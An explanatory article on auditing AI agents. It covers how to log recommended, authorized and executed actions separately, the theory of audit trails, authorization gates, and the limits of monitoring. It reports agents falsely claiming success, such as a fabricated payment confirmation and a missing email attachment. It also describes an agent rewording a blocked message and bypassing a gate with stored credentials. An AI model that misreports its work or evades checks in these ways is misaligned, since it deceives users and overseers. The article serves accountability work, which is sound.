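# Auditing AI Decisions: Separating Recommended from Executed Actions and Tracing Memory

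## What an audit of an AI decision has to establish

An audit of an AI decision examines, after the event, what an AI system proposed or did, on whose authority, and whether it followed the rules that applied. The difficult cases involve agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that work toward a goal in several steps and can act through software tools. A language model by itself only produces text. It can act because the software around it treats part of that text as a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, such as read a file, look up an order or send a payment. The other program carries out the request, rejects it or fails, and the software adds the result to the text the model reads before producing the next step. One task can take dozens of these rounds.

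Many agents also have a memory. A language model does not by default carry anything over from one session to the next, so the surrounding software stores facts, preferences and notes as memory entries and retrieves them later. A decision may rest on an entry from months ago whose source nobody remembers. The log is a list of events that the software writes as it works. An audit trail is a log meant to let someone other than the system's operator reconstruct and check what happened.

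### Origins

The practice of fitting machines with recorders to help later investigators comes from aviation. Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958, and a modern one stores more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) had proposed the same device for robots and other autonomous systems, to find out why and how a robot caused an accident. The draft standard in the 2022 paper has one field for the position the controller demanded of a motor, another for the position the motor actually took, and a third for the robot's decision and the reason for it, though all three are optional. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) extends the idea to AI systems generally and lists decisions, behaviors and effects as separate items to record.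 Tracing an old memory entry to its origin would require a longer record than aircraft or car recorders keep. A flight recorder overwrites its oldest data and typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020).

The relevant earlier work is on provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and the steps it passed through. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model of provenance, *PROV-DM* (2013). The model has entities (such as a file or a report), activities that use and produce entities, and agents, which are any people, organizations or programs that bear responsibility. Its relations have past-tense names, such as "used" and "was generated by", because they describe only what has happened.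 A plan is a separate entity, so an investigator can compare the intended steps with the actual ones.

### Why a log or a correct result does not settle the matter

Programmers write logging statements mainly to follow a program's flow and find the cause of errors, and that purpose shapes what a log contains. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of traceability for language models, cites a study by Foalem and colleagues of 110 open-source machine-learning applications. Training code had the most logging statements and deployment code had the fewest. A count of statements is a crude measure, but an auditor will usually ask about deployment, where a system's decisions reach customers.

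With conventional software, an engineer can often fill gaps in a log by reading the code, which determines the order of steps. An agent's next step depends on what the model generated from everything it had read so far, so the code alone will not reveal it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. It treats permission information, meaning the privileges and limits under which the agent acted, as something to log separately, because neither the agent's identity nor a list of its interactions provides it.

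A chronological log also does not show why one event followed another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what supported it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory entry can cause an action without supporting it. A log showing that the agent read the entry at 10:02 and sent a payment at 10:03 does not establish that the entry either influenced or supported the payment.

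An AI agent can reach the right outcome while breaking policy or misreporting what it did, so an audit has to check more than the outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle refunds and other requests from simulated airline and retail customers under written policies. The benchmark mainly checks whether the agent reached the correct end state. Three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) each attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then read the full transcripts and looked for violations: actions that broke the policy, policies the agent had made up, and claims to have done things it had not done. It found at least one violation in between 27% and 78% of the reported successes.

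The exact share should be treated with caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, some violations were as mild as leaving a customer's question unanswered, and the researchers found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory reward signals. Newer models may also do better. But even at the lower end, more than one in four "successes" included a violation that the end state did not show.

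### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026), a position paper, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to make those judgments. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behavior, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. If a system lacks auditability, auditors may do all this work without being able to reach a verdict.

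The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is partly true by definition, because Nian and colleagues require the auditor to reach the verdict from the record alone. Real investigators also use testimony. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident with volunteers. The investigators interviewed the person wearing the device and the witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the data from the ethical black box. Such testimony can fill some gaps in a record, but it is less likely to help when an agent worked overnight with nobody watching.

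Auditing differs from observability and monitoring, two related terms from software operations. Observability is the ability to see from outside what a running system is doing, typically through traces and dashboards. Monitoring, which Nian and colleagues mention but do not define, ordinarily means watching those signals so that someone can step in when they look wrong. Both help the operator keep the system running. An auditor needs a record sufficient to decide what happened, whether it complied and who was responsible. A dashboard of prompts and tool names can lack the approvals, the callers' identities and any protection against later edits.

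An audit trail can also be sound but omit the events an auditor needs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a tamper-evident ledger, in which later changes can be detected, for fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring events. Nian and colleagues point out that its entries record events such as the start of a fine-tuning run or the completion of a deployment, but not tool calls, retries or approvals. An auditor could use such a ledger to learn which model was in service on a given day, but not what the model did.

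Nian and colleagues accept the value of blocking harmful actions, but argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. They also argue that better-behaved models would not make audits less important, because many failures come from the deployment rather than the model, such as a changed external service, an updated tool, or a human approval. They seem right to me about where failures arise, but this is a reason to keep records and doesn't establish how good the records have to be.

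### The five parts of a verdict

To answer that, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to deliver and work backward to the evidence. They write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding (comply or violate) under a stated policy, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each slot has a matching condition that the system must meet.

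The running example is an office agent that reads customer records, queries an external service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

The first requirement is *action recoverability*, which means the record must contain the actions that matter to policy in enough detail to reconstruct them. Nian and colleagues measure the presence of actions and the detail recorded about them separately. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions for which the record preserves any information, and record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. Suppose the agent made ten relevant calls and the log has an entry for each, but every entry keeps only one of five necessary fields. Coverage is then 100% but fidelity is only 20%, so an auditor could see, for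 example, that the agent sent an email but could not read it.

The context slot needs *lifecycle coverage*, a record of the phases of the run. If a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent tried again with altered text, and a person approved the second version, a log with only the database query and the final email would make the run look clean. An auditor could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or evaded a rule. The measure is the share of phases recorded, together with the amount of activity in the missing ones, because a gap of one step and a gap of a thousand steps can produce the same share.

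*Policy checkability* is the fraction of rules for which an audit's finding is "comply" or "violate" rather than "undecidable". Nian and colleagues limit it to structural rules, which a program can check mechanically against a record, such as "tool X requires prior user approval".

For *responsibility attribution*, the record must connect the action to every person and component behind it. Suppose one agent delegates a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. A log of the second agent's call identifies only the immediate executor. Nian and colleagues count an action as attributed only if an auditor can recover the whole chain back to the person or component that started it.

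The last condition, *evidence integrity*, is that nobody can alter the record without detection. Protection ranges from none to digital signatures. The other four conditions depend on this one, because even a complete and well-organized log proves little in a dispute if an administrator could have edited it undetected.

Nian and colleagues argue for five conditions because each can fail while the others hold. They argue that the obvious candidates for a sixth either reduce to these five (timeliness belongs under policy checkability) or, like privacy, constrain how one collects evidence. They offer no formal proof that the list is complete. They also leave each deployment to decide how much coverage or fidelity is enough, without guidance on choosing the thresholds, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit on a single deployed system. The scheme is best read as a well-reasoned checklist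 for identifying which part of a verdict a given record cannot support.

### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

One consequence of the scheme is that an auditor can use a log to check whether a rule was followed only if the log records the facts the rule depends on. Suppose a company requires a named manager's approval before the agent emails customer data to anyone outside. The log has 50,000 entries, each with the time, the tool, the full arguments and the result, but no field for an approval. The auditor can prove that an email went out, to whom and with what text, but cannot determine from the log whether a manager approved it. More entries of the same kind would not help. Nor can the auditor treat the lack of a recorded approval as a violation, because the log would look the same if a manager had approved every email.

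In general terms, let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let s₁ to sₙ be the steps whose entries could bear on it, here the sending of the email and any approval step. Write F̂(sᵢ) for the fields about step sᵢ that an auditor can recover from the record. The rule is decidable only if

F ⊆ F̂(s₁) ∪ F̂(s₂) ∪ … ∪ F̂(sₙ)

that is, only if the entries, pooled together, supply every required field. When one field of F is absent from all of them, the pool lacks it too, the condition fails, and the outcome is undecidable. The argument makes no use of the number of entries. What counts is the schema, the list of fields that the designers chose before the agent ever ran.

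Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and "required" has to mean required in the case at hand. If the email contained no customer data, the log is already enough to decide the case, because the rule never applied. Evidence from outside the log, such as the manager's own mailbox, may fill the gap, but no later analysis of the log can restore a field that left no trace in it. The converse of the proposition does not hold, because a full set of fields does not make every rule decidable. A rule like "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" requires a judgment about meaning, which no list of fields can guarantee.

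### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, a customer writes to an online shop that an order arrived damaged. The shop's AI customer-service agent looks up the order and recommends a $340 refund. A refund of that size needs a supervisor's approval. The supervisor reads the complaint, decides that part of the order is still usable, and authorizes $200.

The agent sends the payment service a request for $200. The service makes the payment, but the agent receives a timeout error instead of a confirmation. A timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through, but the agent treats it as a failed payment and sends the request again. The service pays another $200, and this time the agent receives a confirmation. The agent tells the customer that a refund of $200 is on its way.

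The customer receives $400, an amount that no person or program chose. The correct figure depends on the event: $340 for the action the agent recommended, $200 for the supervisor's authorization, and $400 for the effect, which is the change in the customer's account. A log with only the line "refund issued, $200, success" would match the supervisor's decision and the payment service's last reply, but it would understate the refund by $200.

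## Recording the recommendation, the authorization and the action separately

The $340, the $200 and the $400 in the refund case arose at different times and in different systems, so no program could have written all three into one entry as they happened. An auditor needs a decision record, a set of linked log entries that keeps recommendation, authorization, execution and effect as separate events. Authorization here means the decision by a rule, program or person to allow, change, hold or refuse the agent's recommendation. The executed action is the operation the outside system carries out.

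### The life of one action

An action starts as a tool call that the model has generated but nobody has carried out. The surrounding software saves the call word for word, and a policy program compares it with the company's rules. A rule or a person then allows the call, changes it, holds it or refuses it. If the call is approved, the software dispatches (sends) it to the outside system, which may acknowledge the request, reject it or fail to answer. Somebody still has to check the outside system, because an acknowledgment doesn't confirm that the change was made.

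| Event | Who writes the entry | When | What the entry needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The software that receives the model's output | Before any check | Tool name, exact arguments, model version, the user request behind the call |
| Checked | The policy program | Before the authorization | Each rule and its version, the facts the rule used, the result |
| Allowed, changed, held or refused | The policy program or the approval system | At the moment of the decision | Who or what decided, the reason, the exact arguments authorized, any expiry |
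| Dispatched | The component that sends the call | Just before sending | The arguments sent, the destination, the attempt number |
| Acknowledged | The same component | On a reply, or when time runs out | The reply and the outside system's reference number, or "no reply" |
| Effect confirmed | A program or person who reads the outside system | After the event | The state found, the place and time of the reading |

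Every entry also needs a timestamp, its own identifier and the identifier of the entry it follows from. Auditors need that link to tell which authorization covered which payment. An agent that handles forty refunds at once will produce forty authorizations and at least forty dispatches within a few minutes, and their order in time isn't enough to match them.

The table lists the arguments three times because they can differ each time. A supervisor or a faulty program between the approval and the payment service can change the amount. Versions matter because companies replace rules and models while old decisions can still be disputed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists what an auditor should see beyond the basic action record, including the versions of the policy, the model and the software around it, the scope of the agent's credentials, and any overrides.

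Published designs divide the sequence at different points. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) divides it into three events (intent, call and result), with a policy check between intent and call. The experiments in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) record decisions, generated calls, dispatches and changes of state separately. They also run each call with its original arguments, without repairs. Software that silently corrected a malformed call would hide the difference between what the model proposed and what was sent.

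### Why the proposal comes first

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has received proposals for records of this kind. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a general logging format for agents. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (2026), by an author who signs as Bradley B, covers only authorization. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are not standards but working documents that individuals can submit and that lapse after six months at most. Sharif's draft of August 19, 2026 is labeled "Standards Track", but that is only the status its author intends. The IETF's document tracker listed the March version as an individual submission with no publication stream. Both drafts lapse in February 2027 unless renewed.

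The March version allowed software to write every entry after the action. Sharif now concedes that such a log could conform to the format and still provide no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. The August version adds a mandatory field that records whether the entry was written before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, it requires an entry before any action that changes external state or moves money, and a second entry should record the outcome afterwards.

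Recording the recommendation before the action also helps if the agent's software crashes. If it crashes after sending a payment but before logging it, a log written only after the action will have no record of the payment. Recording the recommendation first also avoids relying on someone to reconstruct it once the outcome is known, when they may produce a tidied version of the original.

Still, the new field is only a claim about timing. A program could write "before" into an entry that it created afterwards, and nothing in the entry would reveal this. B distinguishes correspondence, which means that two records agree about what happened, from precedence, which means that the decision came before the effect. If the company's log and the payment service's log both show $200 for the same order, they correspond, but the supervisor could have approved the payment an hour after it went out.

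B describes two ways to show that the approval came before the payment. In the first, the approval system creates an unpredictable code at the moment of approval, and the payment service refuses to pay without it. A payment record containing that code must have been created after the approval, whatever the clocks read. In the second, both sides obtain timestamps from an independent service. This works only if the payment service obtains its timestamp at the moment of payment. If neither method is available, B says the record should be marked as correspondence only.

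The code has to be single-use, because otherwise one approval could cover any number of payments. This would have prevented the loss in the refund case. The payment service would have refused the agent's second request because its code had already been used, and the refusal would have shown the agent that the first payment had gone through. The code also needs an expiry, because it proves the order of two events but not how far apart they were. This only works if the payment service cooperates, which a company often can't ensure.

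### Refusals, holds and retries

If software writes a log entry only when an action happens, the log cannot record refused actions. B proposes recording the authorization decision, which exists whether or not an action follows. B also claims that refusals are the records people need most often and keep least often. This is plausible, but the draft has no data on it.

Refusals matter partly because of what the agent does next, as with the office agent's reworded email. A run of refused calls can also reveal a badly written rule, or an agent that keeps probing the limits of its permissions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that, in programs written in its own framework, each approval, rejection or escalation adds exactly one log entry, no other step adds any, and earlier entries don't change. The theorem covers the form of the log, not whether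 the decisions were right.

A refused call must stay marked as refused wherever the software reuses its record. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a gate that checks the agent's history before allowing a new call. The gate counts earlier calls as support only if it allowed them and they ran successfully. Without this restriction, an agent could propose a call, be refused, and later treat the proposal's presence in the history as a reason to allow it.

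A held action needs a log entry when the hold begins. If the software writes the entry only when the hold ends, a forgotten approval request leaves no record, so an auditor cannot tell it from a request that nobody made. B acknowledges that this entry still shows only who is responsible for the hold, not whether that person is doing anything about it.

After an error, some agent software rewinds the conversation to an earlier point and lets the model retry from there. This removes the failed attempt from the text the model reads. If the company uses that text as its log, the attempt disappears from the log too, even if it included a payment that went through. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping authorizations and execution counts outside the prompt.

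The record should also include rejected options, at least those the system showed a person. A supervisor who chose $200 from a list of $340, $200 and nothing made a different decision from one who saw only $340 and wrote in another figure. Sharif's format has an optional field for the number of alternatives the agent considered, but an auditor could not learn from that number what the alternatives were.

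### The refund as linked entries

With the events kept apart, the refund might look like this. The times are invented.

| No. | Time | Event | Written by | Content | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Proposed | Agent software | Refund $340, damaged order; model version | Customer's message |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | Checked | Policy program | Refund rule, version 12: supervisor must approve | 1 |
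| 3 | 10:02:12 | Held | Policy program | Waiting for a supervisor | 2 |
| 4 | 10:19:40 | Changed and allowed | Approval system | Supervisor's identity; $200, one payment; part of the order is usable | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 10:19:41 | Dispatched | Sending component | Refund $200, attempt 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 10:20:11 | No reply | Sending component | Timeout after 30 seconds; result unknown | 5 |
| 7 | 10:20:12 | Dispatched | Sending component | Refund $200, attempt 2 | 4 |
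| 8 | 10:20:13 | Acknowledged | Sending component | Paid $200; payment service's reference number | 7 |
| 9 | Next day | Effect confirmed | Program that reads the payment account | Two payments of $200 | 5, 7 |

The message to the customer is a separate action and would have its own entries. The last column shows that entries 5 and 7 both follow from entry 4. From this, a program with no refund-specific rules can detect that two dispatches depend on an authorization for one payment, and that the result of the first is unknown. It could raise an alert at 10:20:12, before the second request goes out. It could not yet establish that the customer received $400, because the first request might have failed. Establishing that requires entry 9, which depends on matching the log with the payment service's own records.

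Now suppose the shop keeps only "refund issued, $200, success". The auditor cannot tell what amount the agent recommended, whether a supervisor approved or reduced it, or which version of the refund rule applied. The record also contains no sign of a second request. If the customer's bank statement later shows the $400, the auditor still cannot assign responsibility. The agent might have retried without checking, two people might each have approved a payment, or the payment service might have paid one request twice.

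Separate entries are also useful to the shop when no payment goes wrong. Over a year, the difference between entries 1 and 4 shows how often supervisors cut the agent's recommendations and by how much. From a log of final amounts alone, the shop can't tell whether supervisors correct the agent every day or it needs no correction.

Sharif's format would preserve most of this history, but some of it would fit awkwardly. The format has five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. None describes a changed action, so the supervisor's reduction would go into an optional field for human overrides. "Success" means "authorized to proceed" in an entry written before the action and "completed as intended" in one written after it. More seriously, the format keeps a call's arguments only as a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the data. An auditor who already has the arguments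 can confirm that they match the hash, but cannot read "$200" from it. Sharif allows a company to keep the raw data in a separate, access-controlled system, and an audit of the refund would depend on that system.

### The point between the call and its execution

Most of these entries are easiest to produce between the model's tool call and its execution. A program placed there, often called a gate or mediation point, receives every call before the outside system does. It can save the proposal, apply the rules, wait for a person's decision if necessary, and pass on only authorized calls. Because the program has to examine each call anyway, keeping the record adds little work.

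This arrangement is not the default. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. All three control which tools are visible to an agent, but none checks the values in a tool call unless the developer adds a check. Without one, an agent with access to the refund tool could request a refund of any amount.

The most detailed measurements come from Aegis, a gate that Nian and colleagues use as evidence in *Auditable Agents*. Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies configurable policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It works with 14 agent frameworks. It blocked all 48 attacks selected for the tests before they took effect, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls such as file reads and database queries. Over 1,000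 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay, because a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

The false positives could add up over a task. If they occurred independently, an agent that made 30 calls would have about a 30% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once. The 48 successes out of 48 are also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and attackers who study the gate and adapt to it could raise that rate.

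*Auditable Agents* and Aegis also share authors. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three sets of their evidence rely on tools they developed, and call for independent replication. Their figures measure blocking and speed, not whether an auditor could reach a verdict from Aegis's records. Those records include the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, but they identify only the immediate caller, not the chain of delegation behind it.

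Measurements of other systems also indicate that the computing time is small. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the gate in the operating system's kernel, measured 0.73 microseconds to write one audit record. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measured about 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, on one laptop without heavy load. These numbers are not comparable with the 8.3 milliseconds, which include a network trip to a separate service. But even 8.3 milliseconds is negligible beside the 17 minutes the refund waited for a supervisor.

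*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* by Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) does report on the records in its evaluation. The researchers apply policy at the step where a model's suggestion becomes an action, and require the software to be able to show, for each action, who started it, which authority and policy allowed it, what data it touched and which approval it needed. Again testing their own system, they report 98.6% audit completeness, interventions on 94.8% of policy violations and an 86.9% task-completion rate.

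The gate should also be separate from the agent. Sharif's draft lets an agent write its own log at the lowest levels of trust but recommends an independent component at higher levels, because an agent that keeps its own log could omit or alter entries. The company that runs the agent will usually run the gate too, and then the gate protects the record from the agent's errors but not from the company. Sharif's claim that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter entries is too generous in that case.

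### Designs that separate deciding from doing

Designers disagree about what an audit log should record. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, logs only authorization decisions and excludes side effects. Each record must contain enough for someone to run the authorization again with the same inputs and get the same answer, without access to the agent's reasoning or the outside system. This is a good test of whether a log has captured the rule versions and facts behind a decision, but it works only when rules made the decision, because nobody can rerun a human supervisor's judgment.

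A log of decisions alone would also miss how the refund case ended. If the retry passed through the gate as a new call, the log would contain two permissions for $200. If the sending software repeated the request itself, below the gate, the log would contain one. In either case, an auditor could not tell from the log how much money moved. A log of actions alone, however, would leave out the refusals. Sharif's paired entries for high-risk systems come closest to requiring both kinds of log.

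*Mandato* (2026) adds a mandate that a person or company signs before the agent makes any tool calls. It specifies which tools the agent may use, within which limits, for how long and on whose behalf. A gate checks every call against the mandate and logs each permission and refusal with the evidence for it. An auditor could then trace an automatic approval back to whoever signed the mandate. The paper has an evaluation plan but no results yet.

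The separation can also apply to a whole system. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) assigns intent, policy, authority and human oversight to a "control and governance plane", while a "runtime and coordination plane" carries out the approved work. The paper proposes this design without benchmarks. The two planes may run inside one process, so even if a diagram shows them separately, an auditor should ask whether a fault or an intruder in one could alter the records of the other.

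*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) addresses companies that want to adjust an agent's instructions and tone every week while keeping a stable audit trail of what it does. Xi's design puts the adjustable persona in a lightly governed area and the actions in a strictly governed one, with a controlled channel between them. Audit entries attach to a core identity (the agent's name, role and permitted procedures) that nobody can change without approval. The channel took under 0.2% of total running time in both a financial pilot and a test with coding agents. Xi is the sole author, and the financial platform was not in production.

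This arrangement keeps changes of tone from affecting the record of actions, but those changes still need to be recorded. An auditor who asks why the agent recommended $340 will want the instructions in force that morning, and in Xi's design those belong to the side with less thorough records. The entry for the proposal should therefore include the persona's version.

### What is hard to record

A gate can record only what passes through it. Suppose the refund agent can also run commands on a server, and a file on that server contains the password for the payment service. The agent could write a short program that requests the payment directly. The gate's log would not include that payment, even if it recorded every request that reached the gate in the correct order. B openly states that its model covers only systems that request permission at an admission point.

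For this reason B distinguishes deployments in which the action can't happen without the gate's permission from those in which the gate only advises. A refusal shows that the action did not take place in the first kind, but only that somebody advised against it in the second. B requires each record to state which kind of deployment it comes from, although a company may mistakenly believe that it has the first kind.

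The direct remedy is to keep the passwords where only the gate can reach them. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) goes further and has every tool verify a signature on the call before acting, so that a request from anywhere else fails. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* has a useful test of the result. It ran pairs of automated workflows that were identical except that one received an approval and the other a rejection. To pass, the protected effect had to occur in the approved run but not in the rejected one. If it occurs in both, the approval step doesn't control it.

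It is harder to decide what counts as one action. Sharma and Shah use the example of an agent told to "investigate the failed deployment". A manager would consider this one action, but at the operating system level it can involve a long series of file reads, new processes, network connections and configuration changes. Asking a person to approve each of them would be unworkable, but a single approval at the start covers steps that the approver never saw. Xi's design requires approval for the task as a whole and relies on access lists, data checks and logging for the calls within it.

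Approving a whole task at once seems a reasonable compromise, provided that each call is still recorded separately. Each entry should link to the task's authorization so that an auditor can check whether the call fell within what the person agreed to. The authorization therefore needs limits specific enough to settle a dispute, such as "refund up to $200 for this order, once" rather than "resolve the complaint."

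A similar problem arises when a tool does more than its name suggests. A tool named "issue refund" might also email the customer, cancel loyalty points and notify the warehouse. The gate has access only to the tool's name, arguments and reply. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes reusable code that writes a log entry before a function runs and another when it finishes or fails. This would make logging more consistent in agent frameworks, where Yu finds that developers apply it unevenly. But these entries do not show what happens inside the function. The tool's developer would have to declare its side effects in advance or make the tool log them itself, and an auditor would have to trust that the list was complete.

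With robots, the boundary between authorization and execution becomes unclear. A payment request is finished once it is sent, but a robot with permission to carry a cup across a room moves for several seconds, following a stream of motor commands, and a person may step into its path. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore continues the authorization throughout the movement. The agent proposes an action, and a separate governance layer allows, modifies, denies or escalates it. While the robot moves, the layer monitors the sensor data and can let the action continue, pause it, stop it, undo it or hand control to a person.

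In 1,000 randomized simulation trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions before they began. Other methods that checked actions in advance did equally well at that stage, but they detected none of the violations that arose during movement, while the new layer detected 61.3%. When conditions changed in the middle of an action, the layer reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

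The 61.3% detection rate is mostly a product of the set-up, because the researchers gave the simulated monitor an average 60% chance of detecting a violation. A physical robot's sensors could do much better or much worse. Qin and colleagues also prove that no action can bypass their layer, but the proof assumes that the layer is the only route to the motors. This assumption held in the simulation, and the logs contain no action that skipped the checks. The 3.8% of unauthorized actions that went ahead must therefore have passed through the checks and received permission. An auditor of such a robot would need the limits on speed, force and area that the layer had authorized and a continuous record of what the motors did, because a single entry marked "allowed" would describe only the first instant of the movement.

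## Checking the agent's account against what happened

An auditor nearly always has the agent's closing message to the user and the status that the tool returned as evidence about an action, but neither proves that the outside system changed. The model generates the closing message the same way as any other text, so the message can describe a payment that never went through. A status of "success" usually means only that the tool accepted the request and ran without an error. The request may have been for the wrong customer, or the outside system may have queued it and dropped it later.

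*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in tests where the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave agents routine office tasks. One agent, booking flights through a web browser, clicked "Pay". The tool returned an instruction to take a new snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent only waited, then claimed to see a message confirming payment, while the browser still showed the payment form. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number and flight times, and told the user that the booking was done. An auditor who checked the calendar would have found two entries that seemed to confirm the booking, but both were based on the agent's own unsupported claim.

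In another run, an agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached. The email went out, so a "success" status would have been correct, but the call to the email tool contained no attachment.

### How often agents report success falsely

False success means the agent reports a task as done when the outside system shows it was not. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a closely related failure with two yes-or-no judgments. Let φ_exec be 1 if the record of the run supports that the agent completed the task, and φ_report be 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report overstates the result when φ_report > φ_exec and understates it when φ_exec > φ_report. Understating can also do damage, and a similar mistake led to the second payment in the refund case.

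Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. The benchmark compares the final state of a simulated company's database with the correct one. Advani sorted the 1,730 runs that failed this test by what the agent had told the customer at the end.

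| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of failures. False successes made up about 6% of all runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false. The share of failures that were false successes varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its reasoning often contained arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

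Advani labelled the failed runs using two lists of word patterns. One list has claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "refund of" followed by a dollar amount. The other has admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the first list, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither. To check the labels, Advani had people read 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The readers agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86.

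These labels are based on confident wording and a wrong end state, not on a check of each claim in the message. The refund agent's message that a $200 refund was on its way was true but incomplete, and it would count as a false success because the customer ended up with $400. Some of the messages counted in the 45% and 47% may also be partly true.

Independent checks may make agents less likely to report success falsely, which could explain the telecom figure. In the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the system, while in telecom the simulated customer can also act on it and check the result. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one domain of this type and it produced just 15 false successes. The telecom tasks also differ in that customers often need help with a faulty device, and the word lists may fit these tasks less well because several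 patterns match terms for refunds, reservations and orders. A proper test would keep the tasks the same and vary only whether the customer can check the result.

An older result avoids the problem of wording because it uses a status that agents record explicitly. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani analyzed published runs of four models from the GPT-4o generation and found that agents had written "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failures with an explicit status. The figure excludes two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished. It describes older models and doesn't estimate how often current agents do this.

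### Language-model judges and simple classifiers

Companies often have a second language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani measured the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of five such judges, which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

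The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the run without the closing message. Checklists, step-by-step instructions and even the full task specification did not help much. The judges tended to accept confident language as evidence of completion, and they rated runs where the agent falsely claimed success as more complete than runs where it admitted failure.

Simple text classifiers scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. They count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to those that appear in few runs, and feed the result to a standard statistical model. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. It also learned the vocabulary of its domain and scored only 0.66 to 0.70 when trained on airline runs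 and tested on retail runs, or the reverse.

Because the labels came from the wording of closing messages, a classifier that reads those messages might only have learned the word lists. When Advani retrained it without the closing messages, the AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924 on a random split of the runs, which weakens this objection. A more basic limitation is that the classifier never reads the database. It recognizes text patterns typical of runs with false success, so its flags are useful for choosing what to check first but can't establish what happened.

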